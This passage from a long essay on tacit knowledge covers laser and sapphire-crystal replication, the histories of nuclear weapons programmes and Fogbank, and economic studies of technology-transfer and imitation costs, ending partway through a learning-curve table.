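This case involves only one scientist and one laser, but it leaves fewer alternative explanations for the difficulty. The builder was clearly competent, and because he was copying his own laser, neither secrecy nor a lack of contact with the original builder can explain it. Evidently a person can build a working laser without knowing which of its features a second one needs in order to work.

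### How long a crystal rings

The sapphire measurement concerned a crystal's quality factor, or Q, which says how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. If somebody sets a crystal vibrating at frequency f and then leaves it alone, the size of the vibration falls from A₀ to A after a time t according to

A = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷ in sapphire. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size with the highest Russian Q, and less than five minutes with a Q of 5 × 10⁷. Collins wrote that the ringing could last for tens of years, but he seems to have treated Q as a number of seconds, when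 it is closer to a number of vibrations.

Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of the next gravitational-wave detectors, because such mirrors would add less noise to the signal. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to repeat the Russian measurements.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Some energy always escapes into the thread, the clamp that holds it, and the remaining air. The losses add up, so that

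1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

If a Western group had a crystal as good as the best Russian one but measured a Q of only 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the energy loss was happening outside the crystal. Nearly every mistake lowers the reading, so a high value was almost as clear a sign of success as a smoking wall. A low value was much harder to interpret, because either a poor crystal or poor technique could cause it.

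In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Russian team, whom Collins called Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it, but reached only about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them.

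He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. The group worked 90 hours between one Sunday and the next, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸. They then got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which was strong evidence that the earlier failures were not simply due to a lack of Russian crystals. According to an earlier version of Collins's paper, a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford by 10 September with no Russian present.

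It took about a year, including three weeks of working side by side, to get from the first visit to the first success, and then about three months for the technique to reach another laboratory. These intervals are a better measure of the time needed for learning than the twenty years for which the Russians had been publishing, because the other laboratories had put in only what Collins called "some years of effort".

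### What the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov

Besides the short thread and the right amount of grease, the Glasgow group learned what to make the suspension from. They had been using steel piano wire. Checkhov brought very fine Chinese silk thread, because the Russians had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower values. Polished tungsten wire could roughly double the result, but it needed just the right degree of polish and was harder to clamp. The clamp had to grip the fibre sharply where the fibre entered it, but without cutting through. The Russians had already described the importance of clamping, but watching Checkhov repeatedly adjust the clamp by tiny amounts showed the group how much care it required.

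He also showed them how to grease a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin, so their notebooks included entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread".

When the group's leader told Collins what they had learned, he listed patience first. Before Checkhov came, they might experiment for a morning, get the same value several times and be tempted to accept it as the crystal's true Q. Checkhov would carry on for days, changing one thing after another, before he believed such a number. He also did trial runs in a poor vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours the group had been spending on pumping before every measurement.

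Some of these lessons would be much harder to write down than others. The choice of silk, the pumping time and the length of the thread would fit into a short email. Patience seems much harder to convey in writing, but a second-order measure of skill, like the one for cycling, would convey part of it. Collins made up an example for a physics paper, in which the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, while a new sample now takes around seven runs of two hours each. It is harder to see what one would write about the remaining lessons, which concern the polishing, the clamping and the amount of grease.

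### Why trust mattered

The Glasgow group kept trying for months although it had not seen a high value, even in Moscow. Western physicists had reasons to believe the Russian result. It broke no physical law, a false high reading was unlikely, and the prominent Caltech theorist Kip Thorne supported Braginsky. They also had reasons to doubt it. One of them said the Russian method involved a great deal of "black magic". The Russians had let people think they might have special crystals developed for the military, and few Western scientists knew how to judge a Russian research group.

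The visitors from Glasgow spent a few days in Moscow, saw how carefully the Russians worked, and came to trust them. They kept that trust through the three weeks spent on the wrong crystal. Collins pointed out that in research on the paranormal, people would treat such a sequence of events as almost a disproof. The leader of the Glasgow group said he had never doubted Checkhov, because he had watched him predict which changes would improve the reading and which would worsen it.

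This made a practical difference because the measurement took so many attempts. A physicist told Collins something similar about the helium–neon laser, which needs so much patient adjustment that people who didn't know it could work would never believe it. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said. Knowing that the thing could be done helped here, and people can learn that without a visit if they trust the source. Tacit knowledge therefore does not account for everything the visits achieved. The trust was also justified in this case. If the result had been false, the same trust would have led the group to waste more months on it.

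### Secrecy and other explanations

Collins infers from cases like these that personal contact supplied know-how that the written accounts lacked. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) questioned some of the examples and the conclusions Collins drew from them. This criticism came from a collaborator, since Pinch had written the paper about the vet and the ferret with Collins.

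The early articles about the laser were never meant to enable readers to build one. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always showed that its authors had done something, but was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins agreed that the early articles were claims to priority and little else. So the failure of people who relied on them is poor evidence of what a full and honest account could achieve. But half a century later, Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information". He may have been thinking of later articles, some of which were much more detailed.

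One of these texts would have been a good test of whether a laser could be built from written instructions alone. It had scale drawings, photographs, the manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them. When Collins wrote his paper, he didn't yet know whether the group would succeed. Even if it did, it would not have relied on the text alone, although one telephone call is very little contact.

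The laser builders were also guarded in person. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but some laboratories showed only parts of their equipment, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Such reticence works only on visitors who don't know what to ask, so the failure to pass on know-how depends on both the host's reticence and the visitor's ignorance. We can't say how much each contributed to the delay.

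Collins put the lack of cooperation in Britain down to rivalry among the universities, which feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas. Grimbledon, which had little to fear from any of them, helped the others until their enquiries became a burden. When Collins himself told laboratories about useful progress elsewhere, they didn't follow it up. He did not think that military or commercial secrecy explained the British difficulties. The Canadians, who were far ahead, published details and received visitors from all over the world. They also gave engineers' drawings and continuing advice to the firms that bought their patent rights.

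If secrecy and rivalry caused much of the delay, the claim that nobody could build the laser from written sources is much weaker. The loss of six months and £2,000 is also weaker evidence, since better relations might have prevented it. But an open visit would not have revealed the importance of the transformer, because the laser's owners didn't know about it. Secrecy also can't explain why a scientist had trouble copying his own laser. And although the Russians had published the need for grease and careful clamping in a book, the Glasgow group still needed to see how much grease to use and how carefully to clamp. These findings show that source laboratories sometimes can't supply a complete account even when they want to, though they don't show that a complete account is impossible.

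Contact may also have been a sign of a better laboratory. Nearly every laser laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return, which favoured groups that were already capable. Existing connections helped too. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges of information, and one came about because somebody had been best man at a wedding. Comparing groups with and without contact therefore partly means comparing strong groups with weak ones, and there were very few groups to compare. Collins chose a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he said that it was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument.

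This objection is weaker in the sapphire case, since the same group failed before Checkhov's help and succeeded with it. By then the group also had another year of practice and a better crystal. But their leader had seen the readings rise and fall as Checkhov said they would, which practice or a better crystal would not easily explain.

Groups could also succeed without personal contact. Collins allowed for reinvention, pointing to Grimbledon and a French laboratory, which were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser. In July 1999, a few weeks after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire results, using tungsten wire.

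## Know-how that is lost and reinvented: nuclear weapons laboratories

The newcomers in Collins's studies could visit or telephone somebody who already had the device working. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, built on his laser study to ask what would happen if no such person were left. They argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and had no successors, their tacit knowledge would disappear with them, and the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. People commonly say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this is true only of explicit knowledge.

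They meant that people could make the weapons again only by reinventing them, that is, by getting a known device to work through fresh trial and error, because copying the record would not be enough. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, compares this to archaeologists who believe they have recovered the lost skill of making Stone Age flint tools. They had the tools to look at but nobody to teach them, and they can't be sure that they work the flint as the original toolmakers did. Insights read out of AI models may call for something similar, although no person has had that know-how before.

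MacKenzie and Spinardi drew two predictions from their view. Other countries should find re-creating the know-how about as hard as the Americans had found creating it, since there is no reason in principle why it should be easier. And a country that tries to copy an earlier weapon should produce a slightly different one. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the materials, the published physics and a detailed design should find the rest straightforward. They compared these expectations with the history of the national programmes and asked American designers what they knew that was not in the documents.

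### National programmes, with and without help

Several physicists underestimated how hard the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb would be. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the only difficulty was producing the nuclear material. In May 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

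Part of the growth came from a decision to do more of the work on site, and part from an unwelcome discovery about one of the materials, which revealed a gap in explicit knowledge. But many of the hardest tasks were engineering jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple. This shows that physics was not enough, but it doesn't quite show that the missing knowledge was tacit, because metallurgists or engineers might have had it in their textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the historical record was against this possibility, but they called their conclusion tentative because historians had not examined the record with that question in mind.

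The Soviet and British programmes are better tests, because both began by trying to copy an American weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the weapon at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it, but no member of the Soviet team had worked on the American project. The British had both documents and experienced people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory which they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

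| Programme | Start | First test | Years taken | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed documents, no personal contact |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos scientists and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little, mostly from papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

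The documents did not save the Soviet team much experimental work. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his scientists and engineers had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". When he asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. The British could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked in principle, but they often didn't know how to make the components. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the whole programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

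Later programmes followed the same pattern. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, yet the Pakistanis needed several years to master a central part of it. One official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq searched the literature thoroughly and bought much advanced equipment and software, but after some fifteen years it had still not built a weapon by 1991. Inspectors blamed this largely on a shortage of skilled people. Lack of skill was not the only cause, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed the reactor on which Iraq may have been relying.

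The dates in the table don't show how long it takes to acquire the know-how. Each of these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, usually by far the larger job, and they differed greatly in wealth and urgency. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, and in Britain other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. For these reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi rejected any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years".

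The prediction about copies is less well supported than it may seem. The Soviet weapon was very close to the American one, with differences that those involved called minor. The British weapon differed more, but mainly because the British changed the design so that it could be assembled in flight for safety, rather than because they failed to reproduce the original.

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. Its staff had access to the diagrams and data from Los Alamos. They could also draw on the nation's stock of nuclear material, which removes the main complication in the foreign cases. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and they had no success until March 1955. In *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), published in a CIA journal, Michael Aaron Dennis takes this as an excellent example of how hard it is for competent people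 to work from documents alone. But he also notes that Livermore wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, so its failures don't show that its staff would have been unable to reproduce a Los Alamos design from the documents.

The first test in every country after the United States seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if nobody can learn from documents. But these tests came after years of practical work, so the teams had time to reinvent the missing knowledge. Three of the four other countries that went on from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that tacit knowledge matters less at this stage. It may instead matter just as much, but each country may by then have had people who had acquired it.

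### What designers said about judgement

A programme that struggled to work from stolen or remembered documents might simply have lacked some of them. Interviews with American designers help with this problem because they had access to everything their own laboratories had written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters and asking about the design process rather than particular weapons.

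By the late 1980s weapon design had become fairly routine, and it relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. Although these programs rested mostly on well-established physics, the designers thought their work still required considerable tacit knowledge. They described every program as an approximation that they had to adjust to fit the results of past tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive energy came within 25 per cent of it.

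Designers used the word "judgement" for what the computer programs left out, a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust and which small changes would matter. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". Even a recruit with a relevant physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job properly. One interviewee thought there were only about fifty good designers in the country, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

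Groups held much of this judgement. Young designers took their results to senior ones for review, and colleagues criticised every design at length before it went into production. Designers also judged damage to parts. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon. According to one written account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

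One objection to the interviews is that the designers had an interest in saying these things. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only experience of tests could produce good judgement was an argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have liked to say that their programs were sufficient. Both are good replies, but people who have spent decades acquiring a skill may overrate it regardless of their views on a test ban. The designers were also talking mainly about sophisticated modern weapons, which leave less room for error than simple ones.

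The five or ten years of training are also hard to interpret, because some of that time must go on learning things that are written down. A three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958 is more telling evidence. Interviewees remembered that people came to trust the programs more as experienced colleagues left, and one said that they began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how one kind of ageing affected the weapons. The explicit knowledge was wrong, and the people using it had become less likely to doubt it.

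### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much people could do with published knowledge. It recruited young physicists with doctorates but no experience of weapons, gave them no classified information, and asked them to produce a credible weapon design. The name referred to whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons. Three physicists took part, the third replacing one who left early. According to the laboratory's summary report, which W. J. Frank edited in 1967, they spent about three person-years on the work over two and a half years. Experts at the laboratory judged the design credible.

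This counts against any claim that designing such a weapon requires an apprenticeship with people who have done it. Nobody in the field had taught the three the judgement that Livermore's own designers said took five or ten years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not dispute results of this kind. They mention reports that undergraduates, and scientists waiting for security clearance, had drafted roughly feasible designs from open sources.

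But besides a library, the participants had the tacit knowledge that comes with a doctorate in physics. The laboratory also gave them technical support, and when they described an experiment they wanted, its staff sent back results. This let them discover some of their mistakes with almost no effort, whereas a team working alone would have had to build and run the experiments.

The Livermore experts who judged the design credible also had long experience. The three physicists had never seen a bomb work, so they could not have known as the experts did that their design was credible. A country in their position would have had to trust its own calculations or carry out a test.

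Above all, nobody tried to build the weapon. The experiment did not cover getting the materials, making and checking the parts, or organising the hundreds of people who did this work in every national programme. The Soviet and British teams spent most of their effort on these jobs, even though they began with a design that they knew would work. In Iraq, by comparison, designers had produced at least five designs on paper by 1991, each better than the last according to one American expert, but had not arrived at a practical one.

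So the experiment and the national histories are compatible. Three well-trained people could get from open sources to a credible design in a few years, but large organisations needed years more to turn a proven design into a weapon. The first premise of the four-premise argument about delay seems false, or nearly so, for design on paper, but it still holds for construction.

### Does the knowledge vanish or change?

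Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, argues that essential weapons knowledge is spread over many specialities rather than carried in the heads of a few designers. In his account, it includes knowing how to work together, and it changes as people's practice changes instead of simply vanishing.

Suppose a metallurgist and a designer have worked together for years. The metallurgist knows which departures from a specification will worry the designer, and the designer knows which questions to ask the metallurgist. If the designer retires, the laboratory loses some of this knowledge, but the metallurgist still has much of it and can teach the next designer what to ask. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could keep all its specialists and still lose know-how if it reorganised them so that they no longer worked together.

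MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted part of this, since they described judgement as communal and wrote about the skill of machinists as well as designers. They would also have agreed that staff go on learning while a laboratory is working. Their argument was about a long break, perhaps two generations, with no successors. Sims's objection is strongest against people who apply that argument to laboratories that have stopped testing but remain busy, as those in the United States did.

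The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson has described how the end of American nuclear testing in 1992 changed the training of weapons designers. Before then, newcomers learned by proposing ideas, having senior colleagues criticize them harshly and, with luck, seeing one tested. One designer told Gusterson, in a passage that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, that for every twenty proposals "maybe one" would reach the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the reactions. Gusterson's *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) compares three generations of weapons scientists. The last had to learn from simulations, old test data and smaller experiments, without a full test of their own to check whether they were right.

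These scientists probably became better at simulation than their teachers, but Gusterson thought their increasingly elaborate work was bringing smaller returns. Both he and Sims can be right, because a group can gain knowledge in one area while losing an ability it once had. Whether the loss matters depends on whether anyone will need that ability again.

If Sims is right that the know-how is spread so widely, waiting for a few dozen designers to retire would not be enough to uninvent nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of the process.

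### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish an ageing type of warhead and had last made some years before. The best public account is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible, "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records of the 1980s process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The factory was also gone, apart from a small pilot plant.

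NNSA recognised the danger as early as 2000. It planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to develop a substitute material in case of failure. But the new facility opened about a year late, money for the pilot plant ran short, and NNSA dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a mistaken assumption.

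In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to renewed work on the substitute, and $24 million to keeping an idle assembly plant and its technicians ready.

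In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe and said that any new plant for a complex material would run into difficulties. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the task. In the same year, a Los Alamos journal published an account titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which is hard to reconcile with NNSA's denial.

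Others blamed bad management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible mismanagement and no lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment on the Los Alamos article, concluded that the laboratories had only needed to give the job some emphasis. GAO's figures support much of this. The delay in opening the facility was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had carried out its own plan.

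NNSA's plan allowed two years for relearning how to make Fogbank. The new facility opened about a year after its planned date of March 2005, and NNSA has said that it was producing Fogbank successfully by the spring of 2008, so relearning there took roughly as long as planned. Mismanagement explains why the warhead was late, but not why an agency that had made the material before should need two years to make it again. Any new plant would have needed some of that time to start up, as NNSA said, and nobody has published a way to separate start-up time from the time spent recovering what the retired staff had known.

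Los Alamos now treats preserving weapons knowledge as a task in its own right. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) calls this work "important now more than ever" in a magazine issue on preserving, protecting and sharing such knowledge. A research centre at the laboratory collects past data and adds the context that present staff need to use them. The laboratory is also training people, and reports that more than 100 employees have completed a master's programme in engineering technology at Texas A&M University. These are the laboratory's own descriptions, so they are better evidence of what it thinks it needs than of how well its efforts work. It evidently doesn't expect the old records to be enough for people without training.

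### What a second attempt saves

Countries with documents still had to do most of the practical work again, but they did learn from their predecessors that the task was possible. Before 1945, few governments thought an atomic bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Afterwards, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority, though fear of the United States was also a reason. The British test of 1952 helped persuade the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this to a child who sees an older sister ride a bicycle. The child hasn't learned to ride, but is less likely to take an early fall as proof that it can't be done.

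Later programmes also knew roughly which approach to take. The Americans had pursued several at once because they did not know which would work, whereas the Soviet team could concentrate on one that had already worked. This saved effort, even though the Soviet programme took a year longer than the American one. Without that knowledge, the Soviet Union, a poorer country, would presumably have taken longer still or spent more. How much longer is a guess, because no country made the attempt under similar conditions without knowing that another had succeeded.

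Know-how can also come from related fields. Engineers who have worked in civilian nuclear power or on conventional military explosives bring skills that a weapons programme would otherwise have to develop. Dennis makes the same point about the original American project, whose members had no tacit knowledge of building atomic bombs but plenty from experimental physics, chemistry and even amateur radio. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states find such a workforce if they do not recruit it from the former Soviet Union. A country with a large technical industry may already have much of that workforce.

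Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that delays the spread of nuclear weapons but does not stop it. A programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a determined government with enough resources can usually build a weapon. He thinks other countries should therefore pay attention to skilled people and training as well as to materials and equipment, since any extra delay gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that their research did not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

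The cases suggest that reinventing something should take less time than inventing it, because people who know that it can be done, and roughly how, can skip many of the dead ends and much of the doubt. Even with good documents, they still have to make the parts, find out why the parts fail and train people to fix the failures.

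## What it costs to transfer know-how between factories

The cost of missing know-how is easier to estimate for factories than for the weapons programmes, which differed too much in wealth and urgency. Companies often build a second plant to make what an existing plant already makes, and they keep accounts. They also want the new plant to succeed, so secrecy explains less of the difficulty than it did among the laser builders.

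Transfer cost is the money or time needed to get a working technique running at a new site. It covers more than tacit knowledge, because the money may also go on writing manuals, flying specialists abroad and teaching new staff what is already in standard textbooks.

### Technology sent abroad

The economist David Teece made the best-known estimate in *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977). He measured the value of the resources that firms used up in moving a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. He counted the cost of passing on and absorbing knowledge of how to organise and run the plant, control quality and carry out the manufacturing procedures. He left out knowledge that the new plant received as machines, blueprints and technical specifications.

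Transfer costs averaged 19 per cent of total project cost across 26 projects and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent, according to *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) by Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT. For a $50 million plant, that would be $9.5 million on average, with a range of $1 million to nearly $30 million.

Teece excluded blueprints and specifications, so the 19 per cent is roughly what firms still had to pay after handing over the documents. Not all of it is the cost of transferring tacit knowledge. The total also includes basic training for an inexperienced workforce and time spent explaining things that could have been written down, such as a quality-control procedure. But both sides cooperated fully in these transfers, so the costs don't come from reluctance to share.

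Transfers tended to cost less when the firm had already started up the same technology elsewhere. Earlier start-ups would have exposed faults that the firm could then address in its instructions, and would have given some of its staff experience of the job. Teece's figures can't separate these two effects. The difference matters to an outsider, who could buy the instructions but might not be able to hire the experienced staff.

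Firms can also spend money to save time. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty international projects to estimate how much more a firm paid for finishing sooner. An elasticity of 1.5, for example, means that finishing 1 per cent sooner adds about 1.5 per cent to the cost. The elasticities were higher when nobody had commercialised the technology before.

### What imitators save

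The firms Teece studied had help from the source plant, but an imitator usually has only the product, the patents and whatever else is public. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first estimates of imitation costs. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Someone had already legally imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, they relied on detailed estimates by the firm that had introduced the product.

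On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent as long, but both ratios varied widely. For about half of the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent, and for about half, the time ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 100 per cent. So some imitators took longer than the innovator had, even though they knew that the product could be made and could buy one to take apart.

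The 65 per cent includes spending that know-how would not have saved. The researchers counted every cost of developing and introducing the product, including the factory, its equipment and the start of marketing, and an imitator needs a factory however much it knows. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that such things made up 40 per cent of the innovator's spending and cost the imitator the same. On everything else, the imitator would then spend 25 for every 60 the innovator spent, or a little over two-fifths as much. The true share must have differed greatly between a drug and a machine tool.

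Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributed much of the variation to three things that have little to do with tacit knowledge: the share of the innovator's costs spent on research, whether the product was a drug that needed official approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11 per cent, though by about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, and competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

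About one in seven of the products cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, and these are the clearest sign of know-how. Mansfield wrote that in a substantial share of these cases, the innovator had an advantage from long, specialised experience with related products and processes. Patents did not disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily obtain it, "at least for a period of time". Secrecy would have had a similar effect in some cases. For two unpatented products, firms thought a patent would have helped imitators by forcing the innovator to reveal what it was keeping secret.

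The time ratio starts from the day the imitator begins its own research, so it leaves out the years, sometimes many, in which nobody tried. After the first commercial use of an important new technique, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing to begin using it. Mansfield explained much of the difference between fast and slow techniques by how profitable they were, how large an investment they needed, and the number and size of the firms in the industry. A whole industry may therefore be slow to adopt a technique because its firms have no good reason to hurry.

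### Sticky information

Von Hippel defined the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to transfer it to a particular place "in a form usable by a given information seeker". The same fact can therefore be sticky for one person and not for another. For example, an artist who wants to make pictures with fractals gets little from software written for mathematicians, although another mathematician could use it straight away.

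Von Hippel deliberately included every cause of expense in his definition of stickiness, because he wanted to study its effects however it arose. Tacitness is one cause. Others are the fee an owner charges and the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, meaning related skills. In his *Collected Papers*, tacit information is therefore only a subset of sticky information.

Know-how can also be expensive to transfer because there is so much of it. Somebody who wants to copy an apparatus can't tell in advance which of a thousand facts about it will matter, and sending all of them would be expensive even if each one were cheap to send. Von Hippel quotes a physicist who told Collins how hard it is to copy a gravitational-wave detector exactly. The builder might forget to mention that his technician always put a copy of *Physical Review* on top of the glued parts as a weight, and that "could make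 all the difference".

Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 cases in which machines for assembling circuit boards had failed in the factories that used them. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours away by car. They visited the factory to watch the fault and run tests, drove back to study the results with their own equipment, and often found that they needed to return. The work moved between factory and laboratory about twice per problem on average, and seven times in the worst case. The designers had to travel because they found out which facts they needed only by working on the problem, even though each fact was easy to send.

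This resembles what Collins called relational knowledge, which can be written down bit by bit once somebody knows what to ask. If much of the cost of transfer comes from this kind of knowledge, better communication between the two sites should reduce that cost, as should anything that helps newcomers ask the right question sooner.

Von Hippel also pointed out that people have more reason to make information easier to transfer when they expect to transfer it often. Hardly anyone will spend a year writing a manual for a single transfer, so the fact that some know-how was never written down is weak evidence that it couldn't be.

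### Moving a good practice within one company

Know-how is often hard to move even between two parts of the same company, which suggests that secrecy and rivalry are not the main obstacles. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied attempts by eight companies to copy a practice from the unit that did it best to another unit. Using 271 observations of 122 transfers, he looked for the combination of possible barriers most closely associated with the difficulties people had met.

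Szulanski found that three barriers hindered the transfer of know-how more than poor motivation did: the recipient's limited ability to absorb new knowledge (absorptive capacity), uncertainty about why a practice works (causal ambiguity), and a difficult relationship between the two units. Managers commonly blame motivation, suspecting that the source is guarding its advantage or that the recipient resents an idea from somewhere else.

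Causal ambiguity means that nobody is sure why the practice works, or which parts of it the result depends on. It is the closest of the three to tacit knowledge, especially to what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. Absorptive capacity mixes tacit and explicit knowledge, since a unit may lack skills that take years of practice, or may just need to send some people on a course. An arduous relationship isn't a kind of knowledge, but it does more damage when a transfer takes many visits and questions than when a document would do. Its large effect therefore suggests that documents were seldom enough.

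These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. Two units that have spent a year failing to make something work may well find their relationship arduous. The knowledge these companies were transferring may also have been unusually difficult, since firms are more likely to transfer a technology to their own subsidiaries than to outsiders when it is hard to write down and teach.

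Difficulties can also appear after a transfer seems complete. According to a Knowledge at Wharton summary of Szulanski's later work, people may at first use the new practice badly or get unexpected results from it, and once it works, it still has to become routine. If problems keep coming up at that stage, the unit may go back to its old way of working, which a count of successful first runs would not show.

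### The learning curve

A plant usually gets better at making a product as it makes more of it. The learning curve describes this improvement with a simple formula. If the first unit costs c(1), the nth unit costs

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

where b says how fast the plant learns. Each time the total number of units doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20 per cent with every doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. The tenth unit then costs about 48 per cent of the first, and the hundredth about 23 per cent.

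Suppose a company opens a second plant after the first has made 100 units. If the new plant inherited all of that experience, its first unit would cost the same as the old plant's 101st, which is 77 per cent less than the first unit at a plant starting from nothing. The saving over the first 100 units together would be smaller, about 39 per cent, because a plant starting from nothing also learns as it produces.

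| Units of experience inherited | Cost of the new plant's first unit, compared with starting from nothing | Cost of its first 100 units, compared with starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 46% | 87% |
| 50 | 28% | 71% |
| 100 | 23% | 61% |

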